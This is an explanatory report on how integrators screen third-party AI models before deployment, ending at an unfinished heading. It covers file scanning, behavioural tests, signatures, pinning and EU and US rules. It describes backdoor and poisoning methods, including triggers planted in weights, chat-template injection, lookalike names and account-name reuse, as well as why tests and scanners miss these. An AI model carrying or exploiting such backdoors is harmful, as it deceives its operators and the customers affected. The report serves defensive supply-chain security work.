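# Screening Third-Party AI Components Before Deployment: What It Can and Cannot Establish

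## What is a third-party AI component, and how is one screened?

A third-party AI component is a part of an AI system that one organisation makes and another builds into its own product. It may be a model, an add-on to a model, a dataset, a software tool, or a service running on the maker's computers. The party that makes or distributes the component is its supplier, and the party that builds it in is the integrator. Screening covers the checks an integrator makes before admitting a component, and ends with a decision to admit it, restrict what it may do, hold it until more evidence arrives, or reject it.

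Many third-party AI components come from model repositories, public sites where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest one, counted 13 million users, more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets on its site in 2025.

Suppose a company wants a customer-service agent that can read customers' accounts and issue refunds. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions as well as write text. The company downloads a language model from a public repository rather than training its own. It has never dealt with the uploader, and it must decide whether to connect the model to its refund system.

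### Kinds of component

The company's candidate is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The company might add an adapter, a much smaller set of weights that adjusts an existing model for a particular job. It might also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on customer conversations that somebody else collected. That dataset is then a component too, because the model will learn whatever patterns its examples contain.

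A hosted model stays on the supplier's machines. The integrator sends text through an API (a programming interface) and gets text back. Agent tools are the programs a model can call, here the account lookup and the refund function. A company can write its own tools or take them from others. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adds to these components the software packages and container images (ready-made software environments) that automated pipelines fetch alongside the models.

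One download can combine the work of several suppliers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, describes a new layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage the major models before they reach users.

### What is inside a downloaded model

A model usually comes as a folder of files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, an open-weight language model, is a typical case. In October 2025, the main copy of its weights filled three files of between 4 and 5 GB each. A configuration file of under 2 kB gave the software the model's architecture, and a 28 MB tokenizer file set out how to cut text into the numbered pieces, called tokens, that the model works on. The folder also held a 17 kB chat template, a 177-byte file of generation settings, a licence and a description. Since the first upload, contributors had revised the chat template and had edited the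 generation settings to change which markers end the model's output. Such edits can change how a model behaves without changing its weights.

Most users never look at the chat template. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, with no built-in structure for a conversation. The template is a small program, usually written in Jinja, that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* describes a simple one. For each message, the template prints a marker giving the speaker's role, then the message, then an end marker. After the last message, it prints the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model begins a reply. Templates for agents also print the names and descriptions of the available tools, and some run to a hundred lines or more. In the refund agent, the model would get information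 about the refund tool only from the text the template prints.

Many integrators never see these files separately. Developers tend to publish weights at full precision, and volunteers then quantise them, storing the numbers at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. The result is usually a GGUF file, which packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and template together. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in some 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models there. If the company in the example wants to run its model on modest hardware, it will probably download one of these files, including a template that the repackager could have changed.

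Some bundles also carry Python code. When a developer invents a new kind of layer, the standard software has no instructions for running it, so the developer ships the instructions with the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share is small, but well-known models fall within it: their illustration is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Users have to switch on an option before such code will run. Once they do, it runs with the same privileges as any other program they start. (Some older formats for the weights can also run code on loading.)

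### Why the files explain so little

A programmer can read an ordinary refund function line by line and find the condition under which it pays out. That isn't possible with a language model that decides on refunds, because whatever conditions it has learned are spread across billions of numbers, none of which means much alone.

The next best evidence would be a record of the training, including the data, scripts and logs, but integrators seldom get one. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models that disclose their training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Because these figures count downloads, they describe the models people use, which is what matters to an integrator. They probably overstate how much evidence integrators have, since listing a dataset does not prove that the weights were trained on it. With a hosted model, the integrator has even less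 evidence and sees only the outputs and whatever the supplier chooses to publish.

### What a screen looks for

A screen may look for malicious code in the files, behaviour planted in the weights, or unintended defects. Microsoft, which presented a scanner for tampered language models, distinguishes the first two, which are deliberate, by where the harm is located. Malicious code is ordinary malware and can take over the host machine as soon as someone loads the model. Planted behaviour involves no malicious program, because it comes from a rule the model learned during training.

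In the refund agent, malicious code might copy the customer database on the day an engineer first opens the file. Planted behaviour might grant a refund to anyone whose message contains a certain phrase. An unintended defect might be a template from the wrong version of the model that makes the model confuse a customer's request with a tool's reply. Such template mistakes are common enough that Hugging Face complains of formatting mismatches "silently harming performance". Siddiq and colleagues say that some contributors also leave passwords or unsafe calls in their code through inexperience.

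An integrator has to keep these groups separate because a check for one can be useless for another. When a malware scanner clears a file, it has checked the code but not what the model learned. The chat template doesn't belong to any single group, because a few added lines can slip instructions to the model without harming the host machine or changing the weights.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first described the supply-chain problem that backdoors create for neural networks. The researchers trained a network to recognise American traffic signs. Its training data included altered images of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit". The resulting network classified 89.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with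 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. It misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues formally state why the usual acceptance test does not catch a backdoor. A user who outsources training holds out a validation set *D* that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model *F* if its accuracy on that set, *A*(*F*, *D*), is at least a target *a*\*. The attacker needs wrong answers only on inputs that contain the trigger. If *D* contains no such input, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one, however large *D* is.

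Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The same trigger lowered the accuracy of a network trained without the backdoor by only 2.5 points.

They also looked at how people obtained models at the time. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models, some with a hash, a short string computed from a file that will be different if the file is changed. For one model, the published hash did not match the download. Users had given that model 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. That is quite likely, but tampering would have looked the same to those users, and none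 of them appears to have checked the hash.

The worry is older than neural networks. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary form a computer runs. He altered the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted the change, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both whenever it translated a new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, he could restore the clean source, and the backdoor would survive with "no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

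Someone integrating a neural network is in a worse position than Thompson's readers were. The weights correspond to the binary, and the closest thing to source code is the training data and training script. Suppliers mostly keep these private, and even someone who had both could hardly tell from reading them what the network had learned.

### The steps of a screen

What an integrator can check depends on access. Black-box access lets the integrator only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses these terms for the examiner's access, which is the sense that matters for screening, though much of the literature uses them for the attacker's. A downloaded model gives white-box access, though usually without the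 training records, and a hosted model gives black-box access.

| Step | What the integrator does | What it requires | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Establishes who made the component and exactly which files arrived | Files and supplier's records | Only the name and version the supplier states |
| Scan files | Searches code, template and file formats without running them | Files | Not possible |
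| Test behaviour | Sends inputs and judges the outputs | Black-box access | Possible |
| Inspect weights | Looks for traces of tampering in the numbers and internal activity | White-box access | Not possible |
| Decide | Admits, restricts, holds or rejects | Results of the other steps | Possible, on less evidence |

The company scans the files before testing the model because testing requires loading it, and loading is when malicious code runs. Tan and colleagues propose an automated gate that works similarly. It checks file formats, verifies any signed claims about the component's origin and scans the code. For risky components, it can also use evidence from a trial run in an isolated environment, such as unexpected attempts to reach the network. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the component and records why. In their worked example, a model arrives with no signature and in a format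 that can run code on loading, so the gate quarantines it and lists what the supplier would have to provide. Tan and colleagues present a design and an evaluation plan but report no results yet. They also concede that static scanning cannot fully detect a subtle backdoor.

The company would next run behavioural tests, giving the model dummy accounts and many invented complaints and counting the wrong refunds. These tests measure ordinary competence well, but random spot checks miss behaviour on rare inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier and tests it on held-out applications. Something as small as the last few digits of the requested amount can trigger behaviour that those tests miss.

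A screener can inspect the model's weights to try to find such a trigger without having to guess it. Microsoft's scanner does this, so it needs the model files and cannot examine a model that is available only through an API.

The company then has to decide on imperfect evidence. If the model did well in testing but nobody can say who repackaged the file, the company might accept it with a restriction, such as requiring a person to approve every refund above a small sum.

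How far a check can support such a decision depends on its detection rate, which is the share of bad components it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of good components it flags. Bad components are presumably rare, so even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 components in 1,000 are bad, and a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the bad components and misses one, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 good ones, so roughly five in six alarms are false. A higher threshold for flagging components would reduce false alarms but miss more bad components.

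Published detection rates also depend on which bad components the researchers had available. Microsoft tested its scanner on open models of up to 14 billion parameters (individual weights), both clean and with backdoors inserted by its own researchers. An integrator who relies on such a rate assumes that a real attacker's backdoor would resemble those tested.

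## What do organisations check today?

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% the year before. Of all respondents in 2026, 40% said they review their tools periodically and 24% said they assess them once. About a third had no process.

Screening is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The survey's 804 respondents, from 92 countries, were describing their own organisations. They included executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. The question covers any AI tool, whether a writing assistant subscription or a downloaded model, and the process could be anything from a two-page form to weeks of adversarial testing.

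Interviews give more detail about models in particular, though from far fewer people. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners. The problems they identified included missing information about models, gaps between claimed and actual performance, and security risks. Interviews are a less direct record of what developers do than the code they write.

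### Flagged models in public code

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from models that already carried a public warning. Protect AI, a security company, scans models on Hugging Face and publishes the results, which Hugging Face also displays. By January 2026, Protect AI's database listed 16,977 flagged models. Most of the concern is about files that can run hidden code, either when a program loads the model or while the model is running. The database also covers backdoors built into a model's architecture.

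The researchers searched GitHub, the largest public site for source code, for the exact name of every flagged model. They then used Hugging Face's records to find models that others had fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and applications on Hugging Face Spaces, where people publish working demonstrations.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
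| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Some of these references are harmless. The most common name, with 976 references in 350 repositories, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software, and developers mostly use it for that. The second most common is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which the scanner flagged because loading it could run arbitrary code. It appears 594 times in 449 repositories and in 82 Spaces. Other people have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to Safetensors, a file format that stores numbers and no code.

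To find out what developers do with a flagged model, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They replaced each flagged model's name with a common marker and turned each file into a graph of how data and control pass through the program. An algorithm then found the structures that recurred most often around the marker. After merging duplicates, they had 195 patterns, which they sorted into four kinds. In the simplest, the program passes the model's name directly to a loading function. In another, the name first passes through a variable, and in a third, through a function the developer wrote. In the fourth, an "if" statement controls the loading.

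None of the 195 patterns included a step to verify the model's hash or origin, or to sanitise the file. Their "if" statements, where a security check might appear, dealt with practical matters such as which model to load or whether a copy was already on the disk.

The researchers also checked whether the code loaded each model in a way that exposed its flagged weakness. They found 553 such loading paths in the most common frameworks, 533 of which involved files that can run code when loaded. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these, and the developer had omitted the safeguard or switched it off in the other 261. Some of the 261 may be safe in practice, because PyTorch, one of the frameworks, has applied its safeguard by default since version 2.6, so leaving out the setting matters only on older versions.

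The study could miss organisations that do screen models. Its sample consists of code that names a flagged model, so a company that screened the model and rejected it would not appear. The algorithm looks for common patterns and could miss a hash check that only a few projects make. It also could not detect checks made outside the code, for instance in a company's internal store of approved models. The study covers public repositories, and its pattern analysis covers only Python, so it provides little evidence of how companies check the models they bring in for private use.

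A reference to a flagged model in a program's code doesn't prove harm either. The program may never run, the scanner may have been wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues did not try to establish whether anyone had exploited the models. None of the 289 models in their analysis of loading paths was flagged for a backdoor, so that analysis can't show how developers handle planted behaviour.

A public warning on a model's page often fails to reach the people who use the model. Developers of ordinary software have tools that alert them when a package in their project has a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest putting the warning in the download function, since many frameworks rely on the same few Hugging Face functions. That seems sensible and would take developers very little effort, though the warning could only include what the scanner had found.

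### How larger organisations admit models

An organisation with a security department has more options than a lone developer. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) describes several. The organisation can admit an outside component directly or require everyone to fetch it through an internal copy. It can set conditions, such as a fixed version. It can also rely on a vendor's catalogue, remake the component as its own, or keep it out of production.

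Brandes proposes a rule for when direct admission is defensible, using four scores from 0 to 3. *A* is the authority the component will have. *I* measures how firmly the organisation has identified the exact component, *G* how well it controls the route by which the component enters, and *R* how quickly it could find and withdraw every copy. The rule is

min(*I*, *G*, *R*) ≥ *A*.

The rule takes the minimum because a high score on one measure does not make up for a low score on another. For example, a fixed version is little help if the organisation later learns that the component is malicious but can't find where it is running.

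The refund agent from the earlier example would score 3 for authority (*A*), since it moves money in a live system. Suppose an engineer downloads the model from its public page without fixing the version, and the company keeps no list of where it uses models. On Brandes's scales that gives *I* = 1, *G* = 0 and *R* = 0, which is three short of the threshold. The company could raise these scores with an internal store, pinned files and an inventory. It could also lower *A*, for example by running the agent only in a sandbox.

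Brandes assigned the scores in the paper's examples and has not yet tested the rule's predictions on a set of real organisations. Brandes also notes that public documents show what platforms offer and recommend, which may differ from what companies decide in private. Brandes deliberately left the model's behaviour out of the rule, to be checked separately, so a model with a backdoor could score 3 on identity, route and withdrawal.

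Brandes predicts that an organisation under heavy scrutiny will get an open model that needs to run its own code in production through a vendor's catalogue. The paper's example is Microsoft's catalogue, now part of Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. The catalogue has more than 11,000 models from Hugging Face, which publishes the conditions for adding one. The model must be public, have its weights in Safetensors format, and have passed the repository's malware scans. It can't depend on custom code unless someone has verified the code by hand or the supplier is already a verified organisation.

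Hugging Face (2026) also describes how models are added to the catalogue. The two companies choose models that are popular or that customers have asked for, then review the licence and look for custom code. Microsoft builds and scans the software that runs the model. It copies the weights from Hugging Face once, checks them against the model card (the supplier's published description) and keeps them on its own storage, so that a customer's system never has to contact the public site. The last step tests whether the model responds in the right format, and how fast.

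None of these steps tests for harmful behaviour. A model that granted refunds to anyone who used a secret phrase could meet every condition, as long as it answered promptly. Foundry offers customers tools for adversarial testing, but the refund company would have to use them and decide what to test for.

Microsoft checks a few prominent models more thoroughly. Before releasing DeepSeek R1 in its catalogue, it had experts examine the source code and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test the model. It also warns customers that no scan can detect all malicious action, and that they should base their trust only partly on intermediaries such as Microsoft.

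Companies can enforce similar rules in a store of their own. Cloudsmith sells such stores, and its *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* gives rules that block risky file formats and models whose cards name a prohibited training dataset. Unlike the format rules, which check the file itself, the dataset rules depend on the supplier having filled in the card honestly.

Some hosts approve suppliers instead. According to Exoscale's *Trusted models*, the cloud host lets models run their own code only if they come from approved suppliers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Qwen. Customers can ask its staff to review another. Approving suppliers is much less work than reading every model's code, but it helps only if the supplier's account is secure and the supplier is careful about what it uploads.

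Supplier questionnaires and approval boards are harder to study because companies seldom publish the questionnaires or the boards' decisions. A questionnaire typically covers training data, security practices and past tests, and a board of technical, legal and business staff then considers the answers. There is little evidence of how often boards reject a component, or whether they ask for proof of the supplier's answers.

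### What suppliers have to document

In the European Union, the AI Act now requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to give documentation to companies that intend to build on them. The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the duty, and its *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. These include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its licence, the formats it accepts, and information about the training data, including its type and provenance.

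The list does not include test results. Suppliers must record how they tested a model and what they found, but they only have to give that record to regulators, on request. Integrators are entitled to enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, which leaves much to the supplier's judgement.

A supplier does not have to provide either set of documents if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The refund company downloaded its model, so it may have no right to these documents. Open suppliers must still publish a summary of the content they trained on.

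For high-risk systems, whose uses the Act regulates most closely, the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider will need to comply. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Article 25 now expressly mentions AI models. It exempts open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models, even open ones.

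An agent that handles refunds probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a bank's loan classifier would be, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. It is unclear who would sign the agreement if the bank used a model that one company trained, a second fine-tuned and an anonymous volunteer compressed. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a policy study, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest.

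European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists August 2025 as the start of the rules for general-purpose models and August 2026 as the start of their enforcement. Rules for most high-risk systems, including loan classifiers, begin in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products follow in August 2028. As of December 2026, the documentation duty in Article 53 is in force, but Article 25's requirement for written agreements will not apply for at least another year.

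The United States has no comparable general law, and its federal requirements come mainly through government purchasing. The White House budget office (OMB) memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their rules for buying language models. It binds agencies directly and applies to suppliers through their contracts. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), for instance, made it mandatory policy across that department. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

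It aims to stop the government buying models with an ideological slant, so any security benefit is incidental. Still, agencies have to ask for much of what a screener would want. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists an acceptable use policy and model cards that summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may also ask about modifications by third parties but should avoid demanding the model's weights, a limit that protects suppliers' secrets.

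In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, drafted a stricter contract clause that would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in the work (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). Industry objected strongly, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and a revised draft in June focused on government data that passes through language models. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins reviewed it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

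### Who has to test

Duties to test are rarer, and most do not apply to integrators of ordinary products. Article 55 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test the finished system, and Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against tampering with the pre-trained components used in training. The Article 15 requirement is close to a duty to screen, but it covers only high-risk systems and will not apply until the postponed rules take effect.

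It is also unclear what would count as enough. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows official European standards. But European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

Article 25 gives some integrators a right that would make testing easier. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. I expect many suppliers' terms to include such a statement.

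Voluntary guidance is more demanding. Under EN 304 223, a baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, developers and operators re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. If they choose a poorly documented model, they have to justify the choice in writing. Following the standard is optional unless a contract or another rule requires it.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to have policies for risks from third-party software and data, and to monitor the pre-trained models they build on, but it doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. NIST also publishes a framework for secure software development. Brandes credits that framework with giving producers and buyers a common vocabulary, but points out that it doesn't settle whether to accept a specific component.

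Banks faced a version of this problem before language models existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US banking supervisors, issued guidance on the models banks use to price loans and estimate risk. They told banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank should rely more on varying the inputs to see how the outputs changed, and on comparing the results with those of other models. The bank should also ask the vendor for test results and plan for what it would do if the vendor withdrew.

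This is good advice for the refund company too, but varying the inputs is no better than any other spot check at finding a backdoor.

### Would independent auditors help?

Few integrators have the staff or access to examine a model thoroughly, so one proposal is for specialists to do it for everyone. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues for this by analogy with ordinary software, where outside researchers, code auditors and penetration testers check vendors' security claims. Semgrep thinks benchmark scores are a poor substitute because a supplier can tune a model to score well. As a security vendor, it might gain from a market in audits, though that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

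One thorough audit could serve thousands of integrators who would otherwise each repeat the same shallow checks. An auditor could also see confidential records that a supplier would never show to every customer, which matters when purchasing rules discourage agencies from asking for the weights. Governments already evaluate some leading models, but these evaluations exclude almost everything on public repositories.

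An auditor would face the same opacity as everyone else. Semgrep says that we have almost no ability to reverse engineer models and no reliable way to detect backdoors. An auditor who received only the weights might search them with more skill and computing power than the refund company, but could not honestly certify that they contained no hidden trigger. A certificate might even do harm if integrators skipped their own tests because of it.

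Semgrep says suppliers must open their data, filtering and training to outsiders. This would greatly help auditors answer some questions, such as whether a supplier used the data it listed, who could change the training set, and whether the released weights came from the training run the supplier described.

An audit would help less with a carefully planted backdoor. Semgrep cites research by Anthropic showing that planting one takes only a small number of poisoned examples, and that this number does not grow with the size of the model. An auditor might therefore have to find a few bad documents in an enormous training set without knowing what they looked like. Semgrep adds that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. On present evidence, the stronger reason to pay for audits is to verify suppliers' ordinary claims about where their models came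 from. An auditor can do that only if the supplier kept records that are hard to forge.

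## What do signatures and records of origin prove?

A record of a model's origin is hard to forge only if it identifies exact files, usually by their hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which software usually displays as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a 5 GB file produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. If the refund company knows the right hash for its model, it can hash its own copy and compare the two.

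The company still has to learn the right hash from somewhere. If it reads the hash on the download page, anyone who could replace the model could probably replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(model)),

where *H* is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *H*(model), *s*), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact hash. An attacker who alters the model can compute a new hash but can't sign it. A signature could have explained the mismatched hash that Gu and colleagues found in the Caffe Model Zoo, because a valid one on the new file would have pointed to an update by the author.

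An attestation extends this to statements about a file. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describes three kinds of claim that a named party can attest to. An integrity claim is that a model has a certain hash. A provenance claim is that the model came from a certain process with certain inputs, such as a training run on a listed dataset. A property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. SLSA, a widely used framework, specifies what to record for ordinary software builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this includes who ran the build, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of everything the build depended on.

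A signature makes changes to a signed statement detectable, but the statement can still be false. CoSAI relies on reputation to address this. Integrators decide which suppliers to trust, and trust a supplier less if one of its claims is found to be false. That should work fairly well for benchmark scores, which others can test, but it is much weaker for claims that a component has no backdoor, because a backdoor may never be found.

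### Signing a whole model

A model is a folder of files, so signing only the weights would leave the chat template and settings open to change. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's specification for signing the whole folder as a unit. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.

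To verify the model, the integrator's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the signature invalid. CoSAI recommends doing this immediately after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

The integrator must also state whose signature it expects. The specification accepts company certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Publishers using Sigstore prove their identity through an existing account and receive a certificate that soon expires, so they have no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. Sigstore records each signature in a public log. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out, the log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

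### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's Kaggle as another site that has integrated the format. There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face, which has relied on a different system in which contributors sign individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display to learn whether a signature was valid.

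Fewer organisations seem to check signatures than create them. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined KServe, a widely used platform for running models. KServe deployments mostly fetch models from cloud storage or a public repository. The platform accepts whatever it downloads, so anyone who wants to verify a signature at that point has to set up the check themselves. Developers' own code rarely adds one, judging by the missing hash and origin checks in the code that Nguyen and colleagues analysed.

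Computing time is a poor reason to skip checking a model's hash. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

A signature may not cover every file that matters. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), suppliers often sign only some files and treat templates and settings as things to edit later. Adapters cause a similar problem. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that they add parameters to a model instead of changing its existing weights, so a valid signature on the original model doesn't verify the combination.

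The refund company has a bigger problem, because it plans to run a quantised file that a volunteer made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the developer's signature covers the original weights and not the quantised copy. The volunteer could sign the copy, but that would only show who released it, since a dishonest volunteer could also sign a tampered file.

### Names that point to the wrong model

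Many integrators identify a model only by its name. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository copied, almost word for word, the description of openai/privacy-filter, a model OpenAI had recently released. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the repository showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer thought this was probably inflated. A script in the repository installed software that stole credentials from Windows machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face later disabled access to the repository.

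*TypoSmart* (2025), a study of deceptive package names that covers Hugging Face, attributes attacks using such names to permissive naming policies. Signatures protect against lookalike names only if the integrator checks for the right signer, because an impostor can sign its own files and they will verify against the impostor's key.

A correct name can also lead to the wrong model. Hugging Face names have two parts, the account and the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again. The new owner could then upload a different model under the model's old name, and any program that used that name would download the new model.

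A substitution is harder to notice if the model has been transferred. When a supplier moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so existing programs keep working. If the supplier then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model replaces the redirect, and users may see no interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered Hugging Face models that Google had verified as deployable, including several whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of public code repositories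 that referred to models whose names could be registered again.

After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. Microsoft's catalogue may be safer than it was, because Microsoft keeps copies of the weights on its own storage, where a later change of owner would not affect them.

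### Pinning

An integrator can avoid most of these surprises by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version rather than whatever a name currently points to. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a version-control system that identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash. If the refund company puts a commit's hash in its code, a stranger who takes over the name can't supply different files under that hash. If the old version is gone, the download will fail. The company can also record the hash of each file and reject any file that doesn't match.

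On the identity scale Brandes proposes, pinning raises a model's score from 1 to 2 out of 3. The top score requires further support, such as a signature, a verified record of origin or an enforced policy. That seems right, because pinning only guarantees that the company gets the same files each time, even if those files are the Open-OSS malware. Pinning also stops the company from receiving corrections automatically, so somebody has to review new versions.

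For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano go further and recommend scanning the model, then keeping a copy in the organisation's own storage in case the original is deleted or replaced. They also suggest searching existing code for model names, including in default settings, comments and example notebooks, where a forgotten reference could still trigger a download.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

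A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a product. For ordinary software, it lists the software packages. The AI version adds datasets, models and training processes. Tan and colleagues give a detailed set of entries, divided between how the supplier trained a component and how an integrator can safely use it. An integrator can check some of these entries directly but must rely on the supplier's account for others.

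| Entry | How an integrator can check it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and file hashes | Hash the files |
| File format and any custom code | Inspect the files |
| Malware scans and test results | Repeat the scans and tests |
| Permissions the component needs | Run it in isolation, though rare needs may not appear |
| Datasets, their versions and how the supplier sampled them | Not possible from the weights |
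| Training scripts, settings and random seeds | Not possible from the weights |
| Hardware, software versions, and start and end times | Not possible from the weights |

The weights are the result of training and contain no record of the steps. They reveal the model's size and architecture, but they include no list of training datasets to check against the supplier's list, so a supplier could leave out an embarrassing dataset.

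Tan and colleagues would record some of these entries, including the training settings, only as hashes. The supplier could then keep the details private but couldn't change its account later without detection. Until the supplier reveals the details, though, the integrator learns nothing from the hash.

### A gate that checks claims

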